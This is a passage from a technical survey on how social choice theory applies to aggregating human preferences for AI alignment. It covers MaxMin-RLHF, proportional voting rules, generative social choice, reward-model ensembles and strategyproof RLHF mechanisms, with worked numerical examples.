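Here D is a limit on the size of the feature vectors, and ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of others. The theorem uses ε to give a lower bound on the group's loss, compared with a model trained only for them. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the bound for a group of 10% is nine times the bound for the other 90%.

The result confirms that small groups with unusual preferences lose most, but "impossibility" is too strong. No single policy can match every group's ideal when those ideals differ, including the policy Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

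Their method has two stages. The first learns a separate reward model for each group without knowing in advance which annotators belong to which group. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains one policy, adjusting it at each step to raise the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest. *MPO* (2025) shows that this amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as small as possible.

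A small experiment used the language model GPT-2 to write film reviews. One group, which accounted for 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the other wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews without regard to length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These goals hardly conflict, so one policy could satisfy both groups.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. As the ratio between the two groups of annotators rose to 10 to 1, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's. The table gives the win rates judged by the preferences of the second group in each pair, which was the smaller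 group when the sizes differed.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

For the first group, the win rate was between 52% and 58% under every method. MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where its advantage is 2 to 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, too few to be confident about gaps of that size.

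It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. Adding 3 to all of one group's scores fits its choices equally well. Suppose one group scores A at 2 and B at 0, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. Adding 3 to the first group's scores makes B the maximin choice, while adding 3 to the second group's makes it A. The developer has to fix a zero point for each group, for example by giving the starting model's average answer a score of zero.

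### Welfare as a linear problem

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers a way to pursue several of these goals with the same tools. It assumes linear utilities and a known set of questions, each with two possible answers, and measures each person's welfare as their average gain over a model that picks answers at random.

Welfare is hard to work with directly because it depends on the model's parameters through the Bradley–Terry curve, which is not linear. It is easier to work with the model's *impact*. Each question gives a vector, which is the difference between the two answers' features multiplied by the model's probability of giving the first answer, minus one half. The impact is the average of these vectors over all questions. Each person's welfare is the dot product of their weights and the impact, so it is linear in the impact.

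The main theorem is that the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, and that each impact inside it comes from exactly one set of parameters, ignoring parameter changes that affect none of the questions. Maximising utilitarian welfare then means finding the point in this set farthest in the direction of people's average weights. Requiring that nobody's welfare fall below some floor adds one linear inequality per person.

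Suppose two questions are equally common. On the first, one answer is worth 4 more than the other to Ann and 2 less to Ben. On the second, one answer is worth 1 more to both. The utilitarian model gives Ann's preferred answer to the first question and the shared favourite to the second. Compared with a model that answers at random, Ann gains an average of 1.25 per question and Ben loses 0.25.

With a floor of zero, the model gives Ann's preferred answer to the first question 75% of the time. Ben's welfare rises to 0 and Ann's falls to 0.75. The highest floor both can have is 0.25. The model reaches it by answering the first question at random, which is the maximin solution. In general, imposing floors has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them. For the floor of zero, Ben's weight has to double.

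The paper applies this to existing data on people's choices. Participants had judged which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, which chatbot response was better, and whom a self-driving car should spare in trolley problems. The food data came from only 19 people, and the chatbot data from 2,387. The table gives the share of the best possible utilitarian welfare that random dictatorship loses, and how often a linear model of each person correctly predicted choices it had not been fitted to.

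| Domain | Average majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship has unbounded distortion in theory, because a small group may care enormously about something that most people mildly oppose. The data contain no such case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features counted in a recipient's favour but differed over how much each one counted.

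These losses also apply to a simple form of RLHF. The paper proves that if the training questions match those the model is asked in use, a model that answers with its fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities has the same impact as asking a random annotator each time. If annotators also choose consistently and all have equal influence on every question, asking a random annotator is equivalent to random dictatorship.

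On the chatbot responses, the utilitarian model, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and nearly all of that loss came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences.

The trolley figures are the least reliable, since the model predicts only 60% of choices and so gives little evidence of what people want. The paper also added squared features to test whether linear utilities were too simple. This clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, and if the more complex utilities were correct, a model built on linear ones would lose at most 4% of welfare in any domain. But both versions infer how much people care from how consistently they choose, so a careless participant still counts for less.

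## Can minority views be represented as well as the majority's?

When 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% another, RLHF with a weak penalty for departing from the original model nearly always gives the majority's answer, and a rule that picks a single winner always does. A 40% minority therefore fares hardly better than a 5% minority would. Training a chatbot to serve the worst-off group as well as possible can stop it from neglecting a minority, but everyone still gets the same policy.

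Voting rules that choose several alternatives can divide the places between groups. The alternatives might be principles for Constitutional AI, statements that summarise public opinion, or entire reward models.

### Dividing five places

Suppose 100 people choose five principles for a chatbot. Sixty approve principles A1 to A5, and the other forty approve B1 to B5. If the five principles with the most approvals win, the majority gets all five, because each A principle has 60 approvals and each B principle has 40.

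*Proportional approval voting*, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, chooses the set of winners with the highest total score. A voter who approves j of the winners adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to the total, so each additional winner that a voter approves adds less than the one before.

| Split | From the 60 | From the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 60 × 2.283 = 137 | 0 | 137 |
| 4–1 | 60 × 2.083 = 125 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 165 |
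| 3–2 | 60 × 1.833 = 110 | 40 × 1.5 = 60 | 170 |
| 2–3 | 60 × 1.5 = 90 | 40 × 1.833 = 73.3 | 163.3 |

The result is three A principles and two B principles. Replacing a B principle with a fourth A principle would add 15 points (60/4) and lose 20 (40/2).

Real groups overlap, so a general definition of proportionality can't rely on separate blocs. With n voters and k places, a group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one place. *Justified representation* requires that if all members of such a group approve the same alternative, at least one of them approves at least one winner. Here n/k is 20, so a 5–0 result fails. A 4–1 result passes, although the forty are a large enough group to deserve two places.

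*Extended justified representation* closes that gap. If a group of at least ℓ·n/k voters all approve the same ℓ alternatives, at least one member must approve ℓ or more of the winners. In the example, this requires two places for the forty and three for the sixty, so only a 3–2 split passes. The intermediate version, *proportional justified representation*, requires only that the group's members approve at least ℓ winners between them. The *core*, which is stronger than all of these, rules out any result in which a group could use its share of the places to choose a set that every member prefers. Proportional approval voting always satisfies extended justified representation, but it can violate the core.

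Protecting every member of a group, rather than just "at least one member", is sometimes impossible. Suppose nine voters choose three of four principles. Voters 1 to 3 approve the first principle, 3 to 5 the second, 5 to 7 the third and 7 to 9 the fourth. Each group contains a third of the voters, so it deserves one of the three places. But each group also has a member who approves nothing else, so satisfying everyone would take four places.

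Proportional approval voting is NP-hard to compute. Choosing ten principles out of 100 by trying every set would mean checking about 17 trillion sets. Adding one principle at a time, always the one that raises the total score most, is fast but can violate even justified representation.

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced the *method of equal shares* in 2020. It is fast and keeps the extended guarantee. Suppose each of the 100 voters gets 5 tokens and each principle costs 100. Supporters of a principle split its cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. In each round, the rule selects the affordable principle whose largest individual payment is smallest. An A principle costs each of its 60 supporters 1.67 tokens, and a B principle costs each of its 40 supporters 2.50, so the 60 voters can buy exactly three A principles and the 40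 can buy exactly two B principles.

The method can leave places empty. With a 65–35 split, the larger group's budget covers three principles and the smaller group's covers one, and neither has enough left for another. One solution is to raise everyone's budget until one group can fund a fifth principle. In this example, the smaller group reaches that point first, so it chooses the fifth.

A proportional list of principles doesn't guarantee proportional influence, which also depends on how training uses the list. If each pair of responses is decided by a majority of the five principles, the three A principles determine the result whenever the two sides disagree. If training instead applies one randomly chosen principle to each comparison, the B principles determine 40% of the labels, but fitting a single reward to those labels favours the majority again.

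### Writing the alternatives as well as choosing them

Both rules need a fixed list of alternatives and everyone's approvals, but people's views on a question like abortion don't come as a list. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, treat every statement that anyone could write on a topic as an alternative. Their process reaches these statements through two kinds of query to a language model:

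- A *discriminative query* asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A *generative query* asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within a group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, the statement has to be tolerable to everyone, and if r is 1, it only has to suit one person.

To produce five statements for 100 people, the process asks for the statement whose 20th highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats with the other 80.

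With perfect answers to the queries, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*, a version of justified representation in which each statement represents an equal number of people. This means that, for any rating threshold t, no group of 20 or more people can all rate the same possible statement at t or above while all rating their assigned statements below t.

To see why, suppose such a group existed, and consider the moment when the process first assigned a statement to one of its members. The whole group was still waiting, so at least 20 of the people waiting rated the same statement at t or above. The query must therefore have returned a statement whose 20th highest rating was at least t, and the member who received it was among the 20 people who rated it highest. That member rated their own statement at t or above, which contradicts the assumption.

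The process needs generative queries about large groups, which may not fit into a language model's input. Fish and colleagues proved that if a query can cover at most 16 of the 100 people, no number of queries can guarantee even justified representation. The obstacle is a population in which every small group has a statement that only its own members like. Real opinions probably have more structure. Let d be the size of the largest group in which, for every subgroup, some statement gets ratings above some threshold from exactly that subgroup. If d is finite, random samples of a size proportional to

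k⁴ · (d + log(k/δ))

are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, however many people take part. For five statements k⁴ is already 625, so the formula is more useful as evidence that the process can scale to a country than as a guide to sample size.

Fish and colleagues implemented the queries with GPT-4o. The model used a person's written answers and their ratings of four statements to predict their rating of a fifth, with an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. It was poor at finding people who might agree with each other, so a clustering program grouped them and GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group.

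In a pilot in August 2024, 100 US residents described their views on abortion. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o everybody's answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements.

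| | Slate from the process | Slate from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that would prefer a statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who would all cross a common threshold, and it would take 20 of them to violate the axiom. These results are good, but they may be mostly due to GPT-4o, since a single prompt did nearly as well. The test also considered only the five statements on the other slate, so it couldn't check the guarantee, which covers every possible statement.

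Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Length matters because a slate can mislead readers about how common each view is. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one equally long statement for each view satisfies justified representation. Balanced justified representation, adapted to length, requires nine tenths of the words to go to the view held by nine people.

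Boehmer and colleagues also calculated how much the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings are never off by more than β, its generated statements always win at least a share γ of the supporters that the best statement would win, and it makes no other errors. Then a group can have a legitimate complaint only if it is at least 1/γ times the usual size and its members' ratings of their own statements are all more than 2β below the threshold. With β at 1 and γ at 80%, the group has to be at least 25% larger and the shortfall more than two levels. No algorithm can do better on the ratings, and the bound on group size is close to the best possible for long slates. But β limits the *largest* error, and an average error of 0.93 means some predictions are off by more than 1.

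PROSE needs only free text about each person. Its tests used three sets of 80 drug reviews and comments by 41 participants in an online consultation about the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On every dataset, its average rating was higher than those of four simpler methods. On the city comments it scored 3.54 out of 6, against 3.06 for the best alternative. Between 5% and 19% of the statements used to test its slates still revealed a violation of the axiom, compared with 13% to 30% for the best alternative on each dataset. GPT-4o predicted all the ratings, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, so the results don't show how the people themselves would have judged the slates.

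### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can apply the same idea to training by fitting several reward models and giving each a weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score x above y equals the share of annotators who prefer x to y. Two reward models are enough for the five annotators in the running example. One has a weight of 60% and ranks the answers A, B, B′, and the other has a weight of 40% and ranks them B, B′, A.

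The developer can then train a separate policy on each reward model. The chatbot can show answers from all the policies, let users pick the policy they like, or choose one at random according to its weight. The method doesn't require data on who made each judgment or which group they belong to, but it does require data on how the judgments split on each pair, which majority labels leave out.

Halpern and colleagues measure error by the average squared difference between the ensemble's split and the population's. They proved that an error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε reward models, however many annotators there are. Random sampling shows why. Draw k annotators and give each one's own reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair that splits the population p to 1 − p, the expected squared error is

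p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k)

so some choice of k annotators has an average error no larger than this. With k at 25, the error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

This proves that a small ensemble exists, but developers don't know the annotators' reward functions, so they have to find the ensemble another way. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the annotators' split on every pair is known, so Halpern and colleagues use a shortcut. They train one reward model, measure where its choices differ from the annotators' split, train the next to correct the remaining error, and then adjust the weights.

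The tests used four datasets and up to eight reward models, each built from a small Llama 3 model. On prompts held back from training, two to four models were enough to get a lower error than any single reward model could achieve by always siding with the majority. The gains tapered off at about six models. The reward models also ranked new responses noticeably differently, except on a dataset of summaries, where their rankings were more alike.

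The comparison treats a single reward model as giving all its weight to one option in each pair, though its predicted probabilities could also match a 60–40 split. The ensemble's real advantage is that it can produce different policies, but the experiment didn't train them. One of the four datasets also used model scores instead of human annotations.

An ensemble that is perfectly calibrated on pairs of answers may contain no model that ranks a particular answer first, even if half the population does, because the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair doesn't determine how many people rank each answer first. Asking annotators to rank several responses, or to pick the best of several, would supply the missing information.

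### Probability in proportion to support

A single policy can also divide its probability between groups. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that a policy satisfies *population-proportional alignment* at level α if it gives every answer a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank that answer first. Random dictatorship reaches the maximum level of 1, but it requires data on people's first choices. Kim and colleagues proved that with M answers, no rule based only on pairwise shares can guarantee a level above 2/M for every population, which is 0.2 for ten answers.

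The rule instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it in every head-to-head comparison, so this share can't exceed the lowest support the answer gets in any comparison. Call that lowest support u. The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its u.

For the five annotators, A's worst result is 60% and B's is 40%. B′'s is 0, because everyone prefers B to B′. The policy therefore gives A 60% and B 40%, which exactly matches the annotators' split. The rule also does fairly well on the 20 annotators whose majorities formed a cycle.

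| | Ranked first by | Maximal lottery | Worst result, u | Kim and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| C | 40% | 17% | 40% | 33% |

Near-copies can distort the result badly. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and someone adds a copy of B so similar that people choose between the two at random. Each version of B has a worst result of 40%, so A's probability falls from 60% to 43%, and the minority's answer now appears more often than the majority's. The only reason this didn't happen with B′ is that everyone thought it was worse than B.

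A proportional rule also cannot always choose the Condorcet winner, because it must give some probability to any answer that somebody ranks first. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportionality towards the answer whose worst head-to-head result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

One experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to test how much proportionality lowers the win rate. RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but its proportional level was zero because it always recommended the same film. The new rule won only 60% of the time, but gave each film at least 49% of its first-place share. Results were weaker with a small language model, in a test with ten colours and simulated voters. Direct preference optimisation had a proportional level of zero and beat the original model 86% of the time,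 while the new rule raised the level to only 0.09 and won 62% of the time.

### Policies that act over time

When a system makes a series of decisions, people have preferences over whole policies. Even if each policy simply fixes one action for every situation, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so nobody can list and rank them all. *Policy Aggregation*, by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), measures volume instead of counting policies.

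The method represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a flat cut through the shape separates the policies that person likes less than a given one from those they like more. The share of the shape's volume on the less-liked side replaces the number of alternatives ranked below the given policy. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten doesn't move the cut, so the method avoids comparing utilities between people.

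| Rule | What it looks for | Cost, given volume estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | A policy that survives when any x% of people can veto x% of the volume | Polynomial |
| Quantile fairness | A policy that everyone ranks above as large a share of the volume as possible | Polynomial |
| Borda | The highest sum of these shares | Unknown |
| Approval | The most people who rank the policy above a fixed share of the volume | Easy up to about 37%, NP-hard above 87.5% |
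| Plurality | The most people for whom the policy is the best possible | Hard even to approximate |

An algorithm can find a policy in the veto core by letting each of n people in turn remove the policies they like least, up to roughly 1/n of the original volume. Some policies always remain. For quantile fairness, Alamdari and colleagues proved that there is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume. The shape's centre of mass achieves this, because any flat cut through it leaves at least that share on each side. Often a much better policy exists, and a search can find it by solving a series of linear programs. For Borda and approval, they use integer programs, which work in practice but may be slow in the worst case.

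One experiment compared aggregation rules using a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for an incident were on different scales. Maximising total reward left some people with almost nothing, while quantile fairness and Borda gave everyone similar results. The Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) upwards, was about 0.02 for quantile fairness and Borda, 0.29 for maximin and 0.44 for total reward. To measure inequality, the experiment first put everyone's rewards on a common scale from 0 to 1, which favours rules that ignore the original scales.

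Volume also depends on how a developer lists the actions. Suppose that in the only situation, one person wants action a and another wants action b. Quantile fairness chooses each action half the time. If the developer lists b twice under different names, it chooses a only 29% of the time. These methods also need volume estimates for a space with a dimension for every action in every situation, which is far from feasible for a language model writing free text.

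### When a question needs one answer

Proportionality makes sense for the inspector because one visit doesn't rule out the next. Some choices can't be divided this way. A patient who asks about a safe dose needs the right answer every time, and a chatbot needs a consistent rule on whether to report a user's threat of violence.

On contested issues, a chatbot can describe several views without endorsing any, which is roughly what a slate of statements does. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer, or a refusal if necessary, is often safer on these issues than mirroring the population. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can still be framed in a biased way.

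A harder objection is that proportional rules give weight to harmful views. How much weight depends on the rule. When there are five places to fill, a group smaller than 20% isn't guaranteed any of them, whereas a proportional policy would give some probability in every conversation to an answer that 5% of people rank first. Kim and colleagues' rule can give an answer more probability than its share of first-place rankings, as it does for B among the 20 annotators. It excludes any answer that everyone ranks below the same other answer, but one dissenting annotator is enough for the answer to be included.

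Halpern and colleagues offer a partial remedy by removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. They proved a limit on how much this can worsen calibration, but the bound is loose. If the original error is 0.01 and outliers hold at most 20% of the weight, the error after removal could be as high as 0.09, a typical gap of 30 percentage points. At that setting, a reward model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with more than 70% of people's judgments. The test also measures only unpopularity, so it could remove a harmless minority view and keep a harmful one that many people share.

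Majority rule doesn't guard against harmful views either, since one with 51% support would win everything. Under any of these rules, a developer who wants to exclude harmful answers has to do so before the vote, by limiting the alternatives. This is reasonable for medical facts and serious dangers, where the case for exclusion doesn't depend on how many people agree. If the limits extend to ordinary political or religious disagreements, whoever sets them decides which minorities get any share.

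## Can people manipulate the result by misreporting?

A voting rule can only use the preferences people report, and people may get a result they prefer by reporting false ones. In the running example, three of the five annotators rank A, B, B′ and two rank B, B′, A, so Borda elects B. Two of A's supporters could make A win by ranking B last.

| Ballots | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
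| Two of A's supporters put B last | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| All three do, and B's two supporters put B′ first | 6 | 2 | 7 |

In the last row, B's supporters retaliate by backing B′, which they prefer to A. B′ then wins, although all five annotators think it is worse than B.

Lying is just as easy when annotators compare pairs. The two liars need to change only 2 of the 15 records, one each, by claiming that B′ is better than B. With β at 10 and equal starting probabilities, the idealised policy from ordinary RLHF then gives A about 93% of the time instead of 5%.

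### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that nearly every voting rule can be manipulated by misreporting. If a rule accepts every possible profile, always picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three alternatives to win, then it is strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator. Gibbard's version also covers ratings and other kinds of ballot, so asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't help. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because the only lie is to vote for the one you like less.

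Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg found a proof that is easy to follow when there are only two voters, Ann and Ben. Once Ann has filled in her ballot, the alternatives that Ben could make win form his menu. A strategyproof rule has to give Ben his favourite from the menu, because otherwise he would gain by submitting a ballot that makes it win. Ann's favourite is always on the menu, and the rest of the menu depends only on which alternative is her favourite.

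Suppose Ann's favourite is x, and Ben's menu contains x and y but not z. If Ann's ranking is x, z, y and Ben's is z, y, x, then Ben gets y, the best alternative on his menu. But if Ann had falsely put z first, z would have been on the menu and would have won, and she prefers z to y. To prevent this kind of lie, the menu must contain either x alone or every alternative that can win.

A similar argument shows that the menu must be of the same type whatever Ann's favourite is. If it always contains only her favourite, Ann is the dictator, and if it always contains every option, Ben is. The result extends to more voters by induction.

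### Lotteries

In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, for any utilities consistent with their ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of *unilateral* rules, in which only one voter's ballot affects the result, and *duples*, in which only two alternatives can win. If there are at least three alternatives and a unanimous favourite must win for certain, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships.

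The reason is that a voter's influence has to be very limited. If a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives, x and y, on their ballot, the swap may move probability only between x and y. If it also changed the chance of getting z or something better, a voter who cared only about that chance would gain by making the swap or by undoing it.

Now suppose another voter swaps y and z. This can't change how much probability the first swap moves. Any such change would have to affect only the probabilities of x and y, and also only those of y and z, so it could affect only y's probability, which can't change alone because probabilities add up to 1. The effect of swapping x and y can therefore depend on other voters only through how they rank x against y. Unilateral rules account for the part that depends on the voter's own ballot, and duples account for the part that depends on a contest between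 two alternatives.

### Is it enough if lying is hard to work out?

In another paper from 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that a rule might be safe if voters can't compute a successful lie in reasonable time. They found a version of Copeland, with a particular tie-break, for which finding such a lie is NP-hard even for a voter who knows every other ballot. For many other rules, including Borda and ordinary Copeland, they gave a fast method for finding one. The voter puts their favourite first, then fills each remaining place in turn with any alternative that can go there without overtaking the favourite. If no alternative can fill the next place, no ballot will make the favourite win.

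NP-hardness describes the worst case, and later results showed that it offers little protection in general. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied rules for three alternatives that treat the alternatives alike and are far from being dictatorships. They proved that if all rankings are equally likely, the probability that a random change to a random voter's ballot helps that voter falls no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of voters. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz extended this kind of result to any number of alternatives and to rules that favour some alternatives, proving that the share of profiles in which someone can gain by lying falls no faster than an inverse polynomial in the numbers of voters and alternatives.

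These probabilities can still be tiny, and real preferences are not uniformly random, so the theorems don't show that misreporting usually helps. But computational hardness is an even weaker defence in AI training, because annotators rank only a few responses at a time and a computer can try every possible ballot. Not knowing how the others will vote is more likely to hold an annotator back.

### Median rules

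The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters may have any preferences. If their preferences are single-peaked along a known line, choosing the median of their favourite points is strategyproof.

Suppose five people choose the length of a chatbot's answers, and their ideal lengths are 50, 80, 120, 200 and 300 words. The median is 120 and the average is 150. If the developer uses the average, the person who wants 200 words can claim to want 450, which raises the average to exactly 200. The same claim would not change the median. That person could move the median only by asking for fewer than 120 words, which would make the answers even shorter.

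In 1980 Moulin described a family of such rules, which add phantom voters before taking the median. Suppose the current length is 100 words and the developer adds two phantoms at 100. The seven votes are then 50, 80, 100, 100, 120, 200 and 300, so the length stays at 100. It changes only if at least four of the five people want to move it in the same direction. A developer can require this broad support for a change without giving anyone a reason to lie.

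With several features, such as length and formality, the developer can take a separate median for each. This remains strategyproof if a person's ideal on one feature doesn't depend on the others. But someone might want long answers only when they are informal. Kim Border and James Jordan proved that if preferences can include interactions like this between features, even slight ones, every strategyproof rule that chooses a unanimous favourite is again a dictatorship.

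### Strategyproof training from feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to RLHF. In its model, each of k annotators has a linear reward function and compares n pairs of responses. Annotators care only about the resulting policy, and they can lie by answering as if they had different feature weights.

They first show that existing methods can be manipulated. Suppose response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0). One annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. A method that maximises total welfare chooses a, which is worth 1 in total, compared with 0.75 for b. If the first annotator also claims to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the reported total for a falls to 0.5 and the method chooses b. That annotator's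 true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar example shows that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, can also be manipulated.

In the worst case, one liar can do almost unlimited damage. The liar claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, and a nearly worthless response wins because it has a lot of that feature. In the example that proves this, the other annotators' weights add up to no more than the maximum one annotator may report. A developer could limit the damage by putting everyone's weights on the same scale.

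Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method with k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a fifth with five annotators. For methods that don't use chance, this follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If one annotator is a dictator, that person may value one response at 1 and another at almost 1, while everyone else values the first at almost 0 and the second at 1. The dictator gets the first response, which provides only about 1/k of the welfare of the second.

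The proof for randomised methods has a gap because it treats every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and duples, while Gibbard's theorem also allows other unilateral rules. One such rule picks a random annotator and then chooses at random between that person's two favourites. In the proof's example, everyone has a different first choice and the same second choice, so this rule selects the shared second choice half the time and gets about half the best welfare. Moving the shared choice to third place makes the example work against this rule too, so the bound may still be right.

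### The median algorithm and its error

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can vary the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has four steps.

1. Fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry weights to each annotator's comparisons. These are the maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs).
2. Calculate a margin of error around each set.
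3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Do this for every combination of weights within the margins of error.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case score over all these medians.

With perfect data, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The policy provides as much of a feature as it can if the median weight is positive, and as little as it can if the median is negative. An annotator who exaggerates a weight doesn't change its sign, so exaggerating has no effect.

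With limited data, an estimation error can change the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, an annotator gains no more from lying than

C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and C is an unspecified constant. The number κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons reveal less about features that the policy can vary. Four times as many comparisons per annotator halve the bound.

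If everyone is honest, the loss of average welfare compared with the best policy is at most

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* is like κ but depends only on the features of the best policy. The same bound holds if annotators lie only in ways that can never hurt them. Because of the factor k in the second term, doubling the number of annotators means that each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same, or eight times as many in total.

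The first term is supposed to vanish as the number of annotators grows, but this requires the median weight in the population to equal the average. According to the paper's lemma, the two converge for any distribution without heavy tails, but this is false for skewed ones. Suppose 60% of people give formality a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The median is −1 and the average is 1, however many people take part. The algorithm therefore makes the chatbot as informal as possible, although formal answers would give higher total welfare.

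The independence assumption is also demanding, since a chatbot can't easily make its answers more detailed without making them longer.

### Separate votes on separate questions

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a similar result for votes on questions instead of features. If each question has two possible answers and is settled by a separate vote, a person's vote on one question can't affect the result of another. Honest voting is best if utilities are linear and an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely to win. Majority voting on each question and random dictatorship both meet the condition on extra votes. Gibbard's theorem for lotteries doesn't rule out majority voting here, because people with linear utilities can't have every possible preference over combinations of answers.

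The paper also proves that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in the idealised case where it works like asking a random annotator each time, provided annotators always choose the response they value more.

The two annotators in the opening example gained by lying about B and B′ because a chatbot differs from the idealised case. In the idealised case, the model later has to choose between B and B′ as often as between any other pair in the data, so the lie does the liars some harm. A chatbot that can give any of the three answers hardly ever has to choose between just those two. It may also favour high scores much more strongly than the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities do.

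### Charging for influence

Payments can make truthful reporting each participant's best strategy, even when their preferences over the alternatives are unrestricted. The classic method is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the alternative with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others.

Suppose three departments of a company share a chatbot and must choose between versions A and B. The first values A at 10, the second values B at 6 and the third values B at 3. A wins by 10 to 9, and the first department pays 9, the total value the other two lose by not getting B. If the second department claims to value B at 8, B wins by 11 to 10. The second department must then pay 7, because the first loses 10 and the third gains 3, but B is worth only 6 to it.

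*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this to groups that share a fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and training maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, a group that values every response above zero, but not all equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite response. With VCG-style payments, reporting honestly is always a group's best strategy, and no honest group ends up with a negative net benefit. If errors in the reward models are at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying.

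Calculating each group's payment exactly requires training another model without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first is to reuse models saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honest reporting. The second is to stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative payments.

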